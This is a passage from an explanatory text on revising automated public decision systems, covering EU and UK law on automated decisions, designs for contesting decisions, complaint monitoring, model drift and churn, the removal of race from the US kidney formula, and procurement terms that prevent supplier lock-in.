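The check works well for arithmetic and dates. It would quickly show whether the town's program had averaged eleven months by mistake. But if the program averaged twelve, as the specification requires, Lena's refusal would pass the check. The evidence Freiesleben and colleagues describe has the same limit, because they deliberately test decisions against the organisation's own aims and leave disputes about those aims to others.

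### What the law lets people demand

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make them if a contract requires it, if the person gives explicit consent, or if a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can at least obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the automation, as it often does for public benefits, that law must provide suitable safeguards, so claimants need to read it as well as the GDPR.

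The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted "decision" broadly in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, holding that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. An organisation therefore cannot assume that Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply just because a member of staff signs the decision letter.

In February 2025 the court ruled on what an explanation must contain, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the agency believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator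 or a court, which weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.

The court said explanations should help people contest decisions. It also suggested that a counterfactual might be enough, which would tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. If Freiesleben and colleagues are right, an organisation could follow this suggestion and still leave the customer without grounds for a reversal. They argue that the GDPR already entitles people to the stronger kinds of evidence, but this is their own reading.

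Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions in which a person takes part. It lets someone ask for a clear explanation of the main elements of a decision that relied on a high-risk AI system, and of the system's role in it. The system must be of a kind listed in the Act, and the decision must significantly affect her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right will matter only where the Act's rules for such systems apply, and it does not entitle her to have the decision changed. Software that only follows rules written by people generally falls outside the Act, so Lena could not use Article 86 against the town's averaging program.

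The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. It lets organisations make significant decisions automatically on a wider range of legal grounds, while keeping tighter limits on the use of sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must still tell people about these decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so the rules still apply when a clerk approves every result without reading the file.

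Each of these rights belongs to one person and concerns one decision. None of them obliges the organisation to check whether the same fault has affected anyone else. Recital 71 of the GDPR comes closest to doing so. It guides how the regulation is interpreted, and it calls on organisations to correct the factors that lead to inaccurate data and to minimise the risk of errors.

### What designers did with the guidance

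Researchers at Delft University of Technology have tried to describe everything an organisation would need to make its systems contestable. Their 2022 framework, drawn from academic literature, lists five features of the system itself: built-in limits on what it may do, controls that let people correct a prediction, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let outsiders examine it.

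The framework adds six working practices. Developers should assess likely harm before they start, let affected people argue about the design, test the system during development, monitor it afterwards, train its users, and submit to outside oversight. Much of the literature behind this advice had not been tested in practice.

In *Envisioning Contestability Loops*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2024) turned the guidance into a large illustrated diagram and gave it to 18 professional designers in the Netherlands. The diagram shows how individual appeals can change a system. In it, the agency collects appeals in an archive, where a program looks for patterns. If the program finds one, it alerts a human reviewer, who decides what to do and reports to the people responsible for policy and software.

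The designers' task was to improve a system that Amsterdam had planned for finding illegal holiday rentals. It would have scored neighbours' reports by the likelihood of fraud and helped officials choose which homes to investigate. After 33 to 55 minutes of sketching in each of five workshops, the participants had produced ten designs:

| Mechanism | Fully present | Partly present | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
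| Requests for human review | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Explanations | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Tools for outside scrutiny | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Controls over a prediction | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Public part in developing the system | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Public part in making policy | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Monitoring of appeals for patterns | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The designers had information about the monitoring process but mostly left it out. One reason may be that designers are used to drawing what users see, while monitoring happens in a back office. Their explanations also tended to describe how the city had reached a decision but not why its rule was reasonable, which people need to know if they want to dispute the rule.

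Two designs went against the purpose of the exercise. They would have given every resident a yearly assessment with a provisional risk score so that nobody would be surprised by an investigation, but this would have increased surveillance as well as giving people more information.

The designs were quick sketches by a small group, some of whom the researchers already knew, and nobody built them. They cannot show how public agencies handle appeals, but they suggest that an agency that asks a designer for a "contestable" system may get a good appeals page and no process for learning from the appeals.

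### Fifty appeals in twenty-five offices

Suppose a benefits agency makes 50,000 decisions a year and 1% of them, or 500, are wrong. If a tenth of the people who received wrong decisions appeal, the agency receives 50 well-founded appeals. If those appeals are spread evenly over 25 offices, each office receives two a year.

People whose cases were decided correctly also appeal. If 950 of them do, each office hears about 40 appeals and upholds two. Its manager could reasonably conclude that the office makes few mistakes and that the two mistakes were unrelated.

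Now suppose that 30 of the 50 have the same cause, such as wages that arrived early because of a bank holiday. An average office sees 1.2 of these a year, and only about three of the 25 offices will see three or more. When all the offices' appeals are pooled, these 30 make up 60% of the errors found on appeal. If people affected by this fault are as likely to appeal as anyone else, about 300 people have lost money because of it, and changing one rule would prevent more than half of the agency's errors.

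### Coding, pooling and escalating complaints

Pooling works only if staff describe similar complaints in similar ways. Many complaint systems sort by topic, so all 30 of these appeals might end up under "payments" with several hundred others. It is more useful to record what the person thinks went wrong, along with the rule version from the case record. In Lena's town, the codes could look like this:

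| What the parent says | Code | What would settle it | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I earned nothing in March" | Wrong fact | A payslip or a letter from the employer | The caseworker |
| "You averaged only eleven months" | Rule applied wrongly | A recalculation under the same rule version | The head of the software team |
| "My savings ran out in June" | Missing circumstance | Bank statements and a judgment about hardship | The review panel |
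| "Twelve months is too long after losing a job" | Objection to the rule | Old applications rerun with other periods | The council |
| "I couldn't tell how to appeal" | Notice or access | A test of the letter on several readers | The head of service |

A complaint can have more than one code. Two people should occasionally code the same 50 complaints separately. If they often disagree, a rise in one category may only reflect how a new colleague codes complaints.

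Staff should also code the appeals that fail. When the panel rejects Lena's appeal, a report that counts only successful appeals will leave out her and everyone else who objects to the averaging period, for as long as the program works as specified. A bad rule that is correctly applied will keep producing failed appeals. Their number alone does not prove that the rule is wrong, since people also object to fair limits, but the council can use it to decide which rule to examine.

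The number of complaints that should prompt an investigation depends on the kind of fault. If a fixed rule caused the error, one is enough, because the program will make the same error for everyone with the same facts. The Department for Work and Pensions could have learned from Danielle Johnson's pay dates to look for everyone whose employer paid on the last working day of the month. A single error by a learned model or a caseworker may be a one-off, so the agency needs a threshold for these cases. It might investigate when the same code and rule version appear five times in three months, or when the rate of successful appeals for one group doubles.

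The agency then has to report the pattern to someone who can change the rule, which should be the owner named for that choice when the agency drew up its specification. The owner could have 30 days to reply in writing that the agency will change the rule, keep it for stated reasons, or investigate until a fixed date. The reply belongs in the decision log, next to the original reason for the rule. For Lena's complaint, the council would return to decision 14 and check whether hotel staff still make up at least a tenth of applicants.

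Someone other than the owner should run the archive and publish the replies, including the overdue ones. An owner who controls the complaints can hide a problem by recoding them. People who complained about the rule should get a copy of the reply, even if their own appeals failed.

### People who never complain

Complaints come only from people who knew they could object and had the time and confidence to do it. Some people may miss the deadline because the letter is in a language they read badly, or give up when an online form rejects their documents. Others may not want to annoy staff at an office that pays their rent.

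Comparing groups by their successful appeals can therefore be badly misleading. Suppose the 50,000 decisions concern 40,000 people who read the agency's letters easily and 10,000 who do not:

| | Read the letters easily | Read them with difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 250 (0.6%) | 250 (2.5%) |
| Share of those people who appeal | 16% | 4% |
| Successful appeals | 40 | 10 |
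| Successful appeals per 1,000 decisions | 1 | 1 |

The error rate is four times as high in the second group, but its members are a quarter as likely to appeal. These differences cancel out, so the groups look equal when the totals are adjusted for group size. Without that adjustment, the first group looks like the one the agency should worry about.

The agency can find this out by rechecking decisions that nobody appealed. If reviewers took 1,000 at random from each group, they would expect to find about 5 errors in the first and 24 in the second. At 20 minutes a file, this would take about 670 hours, compared with roughly 80 hours to code all 1,000 appeals at five minutes each. An agency that doesn't have the staff time to do this every year could do it every third year, or sample only the groups that appeal least. It could also make appealing easier by accepting objections over the telephone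 or letting advice centres file them on people's behalf. This would increase the number of appeals, so a manager with a target to reduce complaints would look worse for making the improvement.

The same gap matters if engineers retrain a model on successful appeals, which some researchers recommend as a source of feedback. In this example, the model would receive 40 corrections from the first group and only 10 from the second, although the agency made the same number of mistakes in both. Adding the errors from the random sample, weighted for the size of each group, would make the set of corrections fairer.

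## Carrying out a revision and correcting past decisions

Suppose the council accepts Lena's objection that twelve months is too long for parents who have just lost a job. It still has to word the new rule, find out who would be worse off under it, set a date for introducing it, and decide what to do about the parents it has already refused.

### What starts a change

An agency should list in advance the events that oblige it to reconsider a rule or a model, because busy staff rarely find a convenient time to do it. The town's list might look like this:

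| Trigger | Example | What the owner of the rule must do |
|---|---|---|
| A date | The income limit comes up for review every January | Renew the limit or change it |
| A drift measure | Random checks find errors in 4% of decisions, up from 2% | Find the cause before changing anything |
| A change in the law | A court rules that a type of allowance is not income | Apply the ruling from the date it takes effect |
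| A pattern of complaints | The same code and rule version appear five times in three months | Reply in writing within 30 days |
| A supplier retiring a model | A company gives six months' notice that it will switch off a language model | Test the replacement as if it were a new system |

*Drift* means that the cases, or the link between the facts and the right answer, have changed since the agency built the system. Lenders often measure changes in the cases with the *population stability index*:

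Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

If low, middle and high earners used to make up 50%, 30% and 20% of applicants and now make up 40%, 30% and 30%, the index is 0.022 + 0 + 0.041 = 0.063. A common rule of thumb treats values under 0.1 as stable and values over 0.25 as a reason to investigate. The index can be calculated immediately because it doesn't depend on knowing which decisions were right, but for the same reason it misses changes in what the facts mean. When France pre-filled its income forms, a claimant's correction came to mean something different, even if the mix of claimants stayed the same. Only checks on a random sample of decisions would reveal such a change.

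### Testing, releasing and undoing a change

The owner approves the change, but someone who did not write it should test it. In the town, a tester reruns last year's 3,000 applications with a three-month average. The result stays the same in 2,760 cases, 150 refusals become approvals, and 90 approvals become refusals. Most of the 90 are hotel staff who applied in early autumn, just after their best-paid months.

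The council therefore tries a narrower rule. The program will use the three-month average only for parents who have lost a job in the past six months, and only if it is lower than the twelve-month average. This turns 70 refusals into approvals, and nobody loses help. The council approves the rule and records the expected effect, the start date and the conditions for undoing it.

For the next two months, the two versions run side by side. The old rule still decides every application, while the program also calculates and stores the new result. Staff check by hand every case in which the two disagree. This can reveal problems that testing on old files could not, such as parents misunderstanding the form's new question about job loss, but it cannot show how people will behave once the new results count. A lender also never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

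The simplest way to release the new rule is to apply it to every application received from a published date. Trying it in one office first would limit the damage from a mistake, but two families in the same circumstances would get different answers depending on their address. Any such trial should be short, and the agency should recalculate the refusals afterwards.

To undo a release, the town needs the old version ready to run, with data it can still read. It also needs a rule for when staff should act. For example, the duty manager might suspend automatic refusals if the refusal rate is more than three percentage points away from the rate in the side-by-side run. Restoring the old program does not reverse letters or payments already sent, so someone has to review the decisions the faulty version made. If the law changed on the release date, the old version is no longer lawful, and staff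 will have to decide cases by hand until the new one works.

### Why a better average is not enough

The 90 families who would have lost help were easy to find because the town knew exactly which rule had changed. An update to a learned model can harm people just as easily while its overall accuracy improves. Suppose a new model raises accuracy from 90% to 92% on 100,000 yes-or-no decisions:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
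|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 87,000 | 3,000 |
| Old model wrong | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The net gain of 2,000 is the difference between 5,000 corrected results and 3,000 newly wrong ones. Those 3,000 people would have received the right decision if the agency had not revised the model.

The people affected by a new model's mistakes may also have something in common. Suppose 10,000 of the people assessed are self-employed, and the old model got 1,000 of them wrong. If the new model corrects 200 of those results but makes 1,500 new mistakes about self-employed people, their error rate rises from 10% to 23%, while the rate for everyone else falls from 10% to about 6%.

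Engineers call the share of results that differ between two versions *churn*. It is 8% in this example, but it can't be calculated from the accuracy figures alone. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) shows that when accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, churn can be anywhere from 1% to 19%. For a rise to 92%, the range is 2% to 18%. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that the upper limit is the sum of the two error rates. An agency therefore has to compare the two versions case by case.

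Some of the churn may come from the random numbers used in training rather than from the new data or design. A method without random steps, such as the ordinary way of fitting the French fund's regression, gives the same model each time. An agency with a complex model should train the current version twice before it judges an update. If the two resulting models give different results in 5% of cases, much of the 8% may not come from the improvement.

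#### Updates that disrupt the people who use them

Staff who work with a model learn where they can trust it, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) with a game played by paid online workers. For each object, a worker could accept the label recommended by an AI, which was right 80% of the time at first, or pay to have the correct label worked out. Workers could score better only by learning when the AI was wrong.

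The researchers then updated Marvin to a more accurate version. Teams did better with it if it made no new mistakes in cases where players had learned to trust Marvin, but worse if it did. Performance dropped after the update and then settled as players learned the new pattern. A caseworker in a real office would probably learn the new pattern more slowly than the players did, because her own answer would not always be correct and she might wait months to find out that she had followed a wrong recommendation.

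Later researchers looked for ways to update a model with less disruption. *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2021) trains the new model partly on past outcomes and partly on the old model's answers, and shows that this is equivalent to training under an explicit limit on churn. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg, 2023) instead keeps both models and combines their outputs. This reduced churn more than the methods it was compared with, but the agency would then have two models to maintain and explain.

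Low churn is a poor goal when the old model was flawed. If the agency in the example limits churn to 3%, the update can correct at most 3,000 of the old model's 10,000 errors. If the agency is replacing a score because it was unfair to single parents, training the new score to imitate the old one will preserve some of the unfairness.

*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) adapted updates to individual users, which improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by about 20% on average and by up to 300% for certain users. Individual updates might suit a personal assistant, but in a benefits office they could show two caseworkers different scores for the same family. The office would do better to give everyone the same version and show staff twenty examples of its new mistakes before releasing it.

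### When an explanation becomes a promise

Applicants also rely on what they know about a model. Suppose a lender tells Priya, who earns £18,000 a year, that she will qualify if she earns £2,000 more. She takes an evening job and applies again a year later, earning £20,000. By then the lender has a new model, which requires £21,000.

Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan warned in 2020 that counterfactual explanations depend on hidden assumptions, including that the model stays the same. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) uses the term "unfortunate counterfactual event" for advice that a model update makes invalid. The more freely an agency revises its system, the less useful its explanations are to people who need time to act on them.

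One response is to give more cautious advice. Suppose the lender thinks there is a 60% chance that it will still require £20,000 next year, a 30% chance that it will require £21,000, and a 10% chance that it will require £22,000. Priya then has a 60% chance of qualifying if she earns £2,000 more, a 90% chance if she earns £3,000 more, and a 100% chance if she earns £4,000 more. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju, 2020) proves that this kind of trade-off exists between how little the advice demands and how likely it is to still work after a change. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju, 2021) presents a method for finding advice that still works after a range of possible changes to the model, and proves that the extra effort this advice demands has an upper limit.

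Even this advice can fail, because some recommended steps, such as getting a degree, take years, and conditions may change in the meantime. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) shows that robust advice can stop working in this way, and proposes taking expected trends into account. The method needs a reasonable forecast of those trends, which a lender may not have.

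Cautious advice also makes applicants do extra work so that the lender can change its model. If Priya earns £4,000 more to be safe, there is a 60% chance that half the extra work was unnecessary. The lender could instead honour its old advice by saving that version of the model with her letter and using it when she returns. This is fairer to her, but another applicant with £20,000 and no letter would be refused. The lender should not honour advice from a model that approved loans people could not repay, and a public agency cannot honour advice that a new law forbids.

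A guarantee with a time limit is a reasonable compromise for most decisions. The lender might write, "If you earn £20,000 and nothing else about your application gets worse, we will approve it until 30 June next year." Priya could then decide whether the evening job was worth taking, and the lender would have to keep the old version of its model for only a year. An expiry date without a guarantee would be much less useful, since the lender could still change the model the following week. For steps that take longer than the guarantee, such as a degree, the lender should say that it cannot promise a result.

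### Approving changes in advance

Frequent updates also create work for whoever has to approve them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, lets manufacturers submit a *predetermined change control plan* for AI software with their application to sell a device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one.

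Akin Gump's *FDA Finalizes PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024) traces the idea to a 2019 FDA white paper, and Congress later wrote it into law. The FDA published guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices on 4 December 2024 and the current version on 18 August 2025, according to Yoo (2025), in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*. The current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), recommends that a plan have three parts. A benefits agency could copy them for an inspection score:

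| Part of the plan | What it might contain for an inspection score |
|---|---|
| The planned changes | New weights every January, estimated from the latest random checks; no new inputs and no change of target |
| The method for developing, testing and introducing them | A test on 3,000 files kept out of training; error rates for each type of household; two months side by side; no more than 5% of results changed |
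| An assessment of their impact | Which households might face more inspections, how the agency would notice, and how it would restore the old weights |

The plan saves time because the difficult argument about acceptable harm happens once, before anybody has invested in a particular update. It also prevents the agency from choosing its tests after seeing the results. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes planned in the initial assessment do not count as a "substantial modification".

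A plan covers only the changes its writers foresaw. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the FDA's guidance also explains when a modification still requires a new submission. A plan for updating the income limit, for instance, would not have covered the town's narrower averaging rule.

Small approved changes can also add up. If six yearly updates each change up to 5% of results, as many as 30% could differ from those of the version the regulator examined. An agency should compare each new version with the original as well as the previous one, and seek new approval when the total difference from the original exceeds a fixed limit.

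### Removing race from the American kidney formula

The United States recently changed a formula that had affected patients for more than twenty years, and then recalculated some of its past effects. Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. The estimate is called eGFR, and a lower eGFR means worse kidney function. In 1999, one widely used formula added a term for race that raised the estimate for Black patients by 21.2%. Another formula, published in 2009, raised it by 15.9%, according to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI estimated glomerular filtration*.

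The difference mattered most for transplants. Under American rules, an adult starts building up waiting time for a kidney when the estimate falls to 20 or when regular dialysis begins. Suppose two patients have identical blood tests, and the 2009 formula without its race term gives 19 for both. The patient who is not Black can start building up waiting time. For the Black patient, the formula multiplies 19 by 1.159, which gives about 22, so she has to wait until her kidneys get worse.

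#### Who decided, and what replaced the old formula

In 2020, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* describes how the task force compared 26 approaches over ten months and heard testimony from patients, medical staff and the public. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, it judged each approach on six criteria, which included how accurate the approach was, how easily it could be introduced and how it would affect care. The task force recommended that all American laboratories immediately adopt a new creatinine formula that researchers had fitted without race.

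Fitting the formula again changed the results for everyone. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, a critic of the decision, compares the average errors:

| Patients | 2009 formula | 2021 formula |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.7 too high | 3.6 too low |
| Not Black | 0.5 too high | 3.9 too high |

Williams cites projections that the new formula would remove a diagnosis of kidney disease from 5.51 million adults who are not Black and give one to 434,000 Black adults. He argues that the race term improved the estimates, whatever causes the difference in creatinine, and that separate formulas for Black and other patients would be the most accurate.

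His figures show that the revision created new errors, which its supporters need to justify. The figures also show that the old formula overestimated Black patients' kidney function on average, which could delay their treatment. The choice between the two formulas therefore depended partly on which mistakes were worse. Critics of the race term also objected that doctors applied racial categories inconsistently, especially to people with mixed ancestry, and a separate formula would have the same problem.

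Better data may eventually make the choice easier. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* reports that, in an English study of people with moderate kidney disease, the 2021 creatinine formula was less accurate for Black participants than for white participants. The researchers found no evidence of such a difference in formulas that used cystatin C, another substance in the blood.

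#### Giving back waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the national transplant system, banned formulas with a race term from 27 July 2022. The race term had been in use for about 23 years. The ban applied only to new calculations, so people who had joined the list late because of the old formula stayed behind others with equally damaged kidneys. HRSA's *Six-month monitoring report for OPTN race-neutral eGFR calculations requirement now available* counted 6,629 new Black candidates in the first six months of the ban, compared with 6,605 before it.

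Two of the network's committees then proposed to correct the waiting times. A briefing for its board, *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate (eGFR)* (Poff, 2022), explains how they settled the details. The committees had planned to make the correction voluntary because they feared that hospitals with long lists would object to the work. But they agreed with the most frequent public comment, which was that every hospital should have to take part because otherwise a patient's waiting time would depend on where she had registered.

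From 5 January 2023, each hospital had 365 days to review its whole waiting list. A Black candidate qualified if an old test gave a result above 20 with the race term and 20 or less without it. A candidate whose result fell from 22 to 19 qualified, but one whose result fell from 14 to 11 did not, because 14 was already low enough. If the qualifying test dated from 1 December 2020, the candidate's waiting time now began on that day, even if she had joined the list later.

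Some committee members wanted to leave out patients whose waiting time had started with dialysis. They argued that many of these patients had joined late because their doctors referred them late, which happens to patients of every race. Others replied that an inflated estimate could have caused the late referral. The committees included these patients but required the same evidence from them as from other patients.

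Large laboratories had routinely printed one value for Black patients and another for everyone else, which made many of the corrections possible. Hospitals could prove a claim with a laboratory report showing both values, or with an old result and a new calculation. The committees considered and rejected giving every eligible patient the same amount of waiting time, because the formula had delayed some people much longer than others. Hospitals had to write to all their kidney candidates before and after the review.

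#### How many people it reached

AP's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that by June 2025, more than 21,000 candidates had been credited with extra waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years, and 7,484 of them had received a kidney. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports a total of 51,061 years for 21,119 candidates, an average of about 2.4 years each. Good Morning America spoke to a patient whose waiting-time start date moved from April 2019 to 2015.

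Both news reports describe a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that compared transplant rates before and after the policy began. The rate for Black patients rose immediately by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings but did not keep rising. The rate for other patients did not change significantly, perhaps because the total number of transplants was growing. If the number of kidneys were fixed, moving one patient up the list would move another down.

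The network's own figures are weaker evidence. Li (2024), in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, found that Black candidates' chance of a transplant from a deceased donor within a year of listing rose from 23.7% to 26.9%. But the chance for Asian candidates, whom the correction did not cover, rose by about as much, from 18.0% to 21.3%, so something else was probably helping both groups. The ban and the correction also overlapped, so the comparison mixes their effects.

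Fewer than one in three Black candidates received any extra time. Some had no earlier test because doctors discovered their disease only when their kidneys failed. Others may have had tests that nobody could find. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* describes what happened to 274 patients whom one hospital considered eligible:

| Outcome | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received extra waiting time | 109 |
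| Lacked the required laboratory records | 104 |
| Had left the list | 26 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

Of the 213 patients who could still have benefited, nearly half received nothing because the records were missing. The largest correction at this hospital was 21 years, so a patient might have needed a test from the early 2000s, possibly from another health system.

Since January 2024, hospitals have had to check every new candidate for an old test that might qualify. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) proposed further rules to the network's board in June 2025. Hospitals would have to record which sources they search and tell patients the outcome within 10 business days of learning it.

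Extra waiting time also did not settle claims for harm patients had already suffered. In February 2026, a federal judge in Georgia let a Black veteran's discrimination suit against the organisation that ran the network go ahead (Caulder, 2026, *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit*). The same month, another judge was considering whether a similar case could proceed on behalf of patients nationwide (Daily Journal, 2026, *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit*).

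### Deciding which past decisions to reopen

An agency does not have to reopen every decision made under a rule it has since improved. The town correctly refused Lena under the rule that applied in May, and the council could reasonably limit the new rule to parents who apply from now on. If a court had found the twelve-month average unlawful, or the program had miscalculated it, the town would owe her a correction.

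The kidney case also raises the question of whether an old decision still affects people today. A late start date kept patients further back in the queue until someone changed it. Similarly, inspectors may keep visiting a family because of an old fraud marker. An agency has good reason to remove such a marker even if staff followed the rules when they added it.

Once an agency decides to correct past decisions, it should look for the people affected instead of waiting for them to apply. In the earlier example of the bank-holiday fault, 300 people lost money and only 30 appealed. A scheme that relied on claims might miss most of the other 270. Because the town stores each parameter with its dates, it can rerun the old cases automatically and send staff only those whose result changes.

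Before it starts, the agency should also decide what to do about missing records. It could accept weaker evidence, such as a bank statement in place of a payslip, or pay a standard amount. Suppose 300 people lost an average of £400 each, and half of their records are missing. Paying those 150 people the average would cost £60,000 and would overpay some and underpay others, but this is probably fairer than paying them nothing. Using an average is harder to justify for a transplant waiting list, because a patient credited with more waiting time than she lost may delay someone else's transplant.

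Recalculation will also show that some people received too much. If the agency says it will reclaim the money, families will have good reason not to cooperate with a scheme meant to help them. Where the law allows, the agency should promise in advance not to recover overpayments that resulted from its own mistake. It also has to send the corrected results to other offices that used the old ones, and replace the old results in its training data so that it does not train the next model on the errors.

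### The costs of changing often

People need to know the rules before they can plan around them. Every change also creates a date from which similar cases are decided differently. A family that applies on 31 March may get help that an identical family is refused on 1 April. An agency that retrains a model every month creates twelve such dates a year, and a panel hearing old appeals has to work with twelve versions of the model.

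Staff also need time to learn where a new model goes wrong. If that takes caseworkers six weeks and the agency replaces the model every four, they will never know when to trust it. Leaving a model unchanged for years also causes problems, as the French fund's outdated score showed.

An agency can make revisions less disruptive by collecting minor improvements into one or two releases a year and publishing the dates. Families already receiving help could keep their old terms until their award ends, although staff would have to apply two sets of rules for a while.

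An agency should correct serious errors without waiting for the next release. The bank-holiday fault harms about 25 people a month, so a five-month delay would harm about 125 more. If an update would raise a model's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points and would confuse the staff who use it, the agency can safely leave it until the spring.

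## Contracts, laws and regulators that keep revision possible

The council can vote for a better averaging rule, but if a supplier owns the program, the council needs the supplier to make the change. A contract signed years earlier often determines what a public body can revise. Laws and regulators can also make an agency review a system it would rather leave alone.

### What it costs to leave a supplier

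Suppose a benefits agency could move to a better system that would save £2 million a year over the next five years, or £10 million in all. Leaving the present supplier would cost £12 million, so the agency stays. If its contract had let it export its rules, model, data and logs in a form another supplier could use, leaving might have cost half as much, and the agency would have gained £4 million by moving. The costs might break down like this:

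| Cost of leaving, in £ million | Without export rights | With export rights |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what the old program does and rewriting it | 4 | 1 |
| Converting the data | 3 | 0.5 |
| Running both systems side by side | 3 | 2.5 |
| Retraining staff | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 6 |

The figure in the first row is large because someone has to reconstruct the old rules. The researchers who rewrote the French tax program needed more than a year to work out what its instructions did. Export rights don't reduce retraining, because staff have to learn the new system either way.

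The agency benefits from these rights even if it never leaves. Without them, the supplier can raise its price by almost £400,000 a year before it becomes worthwhile for the agency to leave. With them, the supplier would have to cut its price by £800,000 a year to keep the agency.

A buyer can use the same figures to decide how much to pay for export rights. If there is an even chance at signing that a better system will appear, the rights are worth about £2 million on average, leaving aside their effect on the price. The result also depends on how far ahead the agency plans. Over seven years the better system would save £14 million, so the agency would switch even without export rights.

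### Terms to settle before signing

If a contract promises only "the data", the supplier may hand over a spreadsheet with unexplained column names. For written rules, the agency needs the code, the dated parameters and the tests. For a learned model, it needs the weights, the training data and settings, and the code that prepares each person's facts for the model. Once a year, a team independent of the supplier could load the export onto its own computers and recalculate 100 old decisions. If only 70 match the original results, the team can use the other 30 to find out what is missing from the export.

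Some suppliers will not hand over source code to a customer. They may agree to *escrow*, in which a third party holds the code and releases it if the supplier closes or stops supporting the product. Escrow is useful only if the supplier deposits every new version and somebody checks that the deposited code runs.

The contract should also set the price and speed of changes, because once the system is running, only one company can make them. The town's contract might require the company to change a parameter value within five working days at no charge, add a new rule within 60 days at a fixed daily rate, and update the system for any change in the law before that change takes effect. Bidders will add the expected work to their price, so the town pays for some changes it never requests. The town would save money by letting its own staff edit the parameters.

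An agency that rents a language model can lose it when the vendor switches to a newer one. The town ran its old and new averaging rules side by side for two months. If rerunning old files and getting approval each take another month, the change takes four months, and 60 days' notice is too short. Six months' notice would leave some time to try a second replacement if the first one failed. If an agency runs an openly licensed model on its own computers, a vendor can't force it to retire the model, but the agency has to maintain the model itself.

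An exit plan sets out how long the supplier must keep the service running after the contract ends, what it charges for this, who moves the data, and when the supplier deletes its copies. The agency should agree on the plan before it awards the contract, while the supplier still has competitors.

### American and European purchasing rules

The US government's main instructions on buying AI are in memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), from the White House budget office. They apply to contracts resulting from invitations to bid issued at least 180 days after 3 April 2025, and to later extensions of older contracts. They do not cover national security systems or common commercial products, such as word processors, that merely contain some AI.

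Under the memorandum, agencies must include terms that reduce the risk of lock-in, such as transfer of knowledge, portable data and models, rights to code and models produced under the contract, and clear licensing and pricing. Agencies must also be able to test a system regularly, for instance every quarter, on data the supplier cannot see. A supplier that knew the test cases could tune its model to them. Vought only encourages agencies to require a return to the previous version if a new one performs badly, and asks them to set criteria for ending the use of a system "where practicable".

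The memorandum also directs agencies to arrange the data transfer with the supplier as soon as they decide not to extend a contract. By then the supplier has little reason to help, so an agency that hasn't already settled the details may have to pay heavily for the transfer.

A newer, more specific clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, took effect on 19 October 2026 for language models that handle government data. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists the main duties. Contractors must give 30 days' written notice before they add or replace a model. If the company behind a model retires it, the contractor must report this within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the successor. Contractors must also support the export of government data in open or standard formats.

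The five days start with the model company's announcement, so they don't guarantee how long the old model will keep working. If a contractor learns of a shutdown 60 days ahead, the agency might have only about 53 days left.

When a contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete the government's data and custom developments, including backups and any model weights adjusted for the agency, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. Deletion protects privacy, but if a court finds the decisions unlawful years later, the agency may no longer have the model version that made them. The officer should therefore have someone test the export before the contractor deletes anything.

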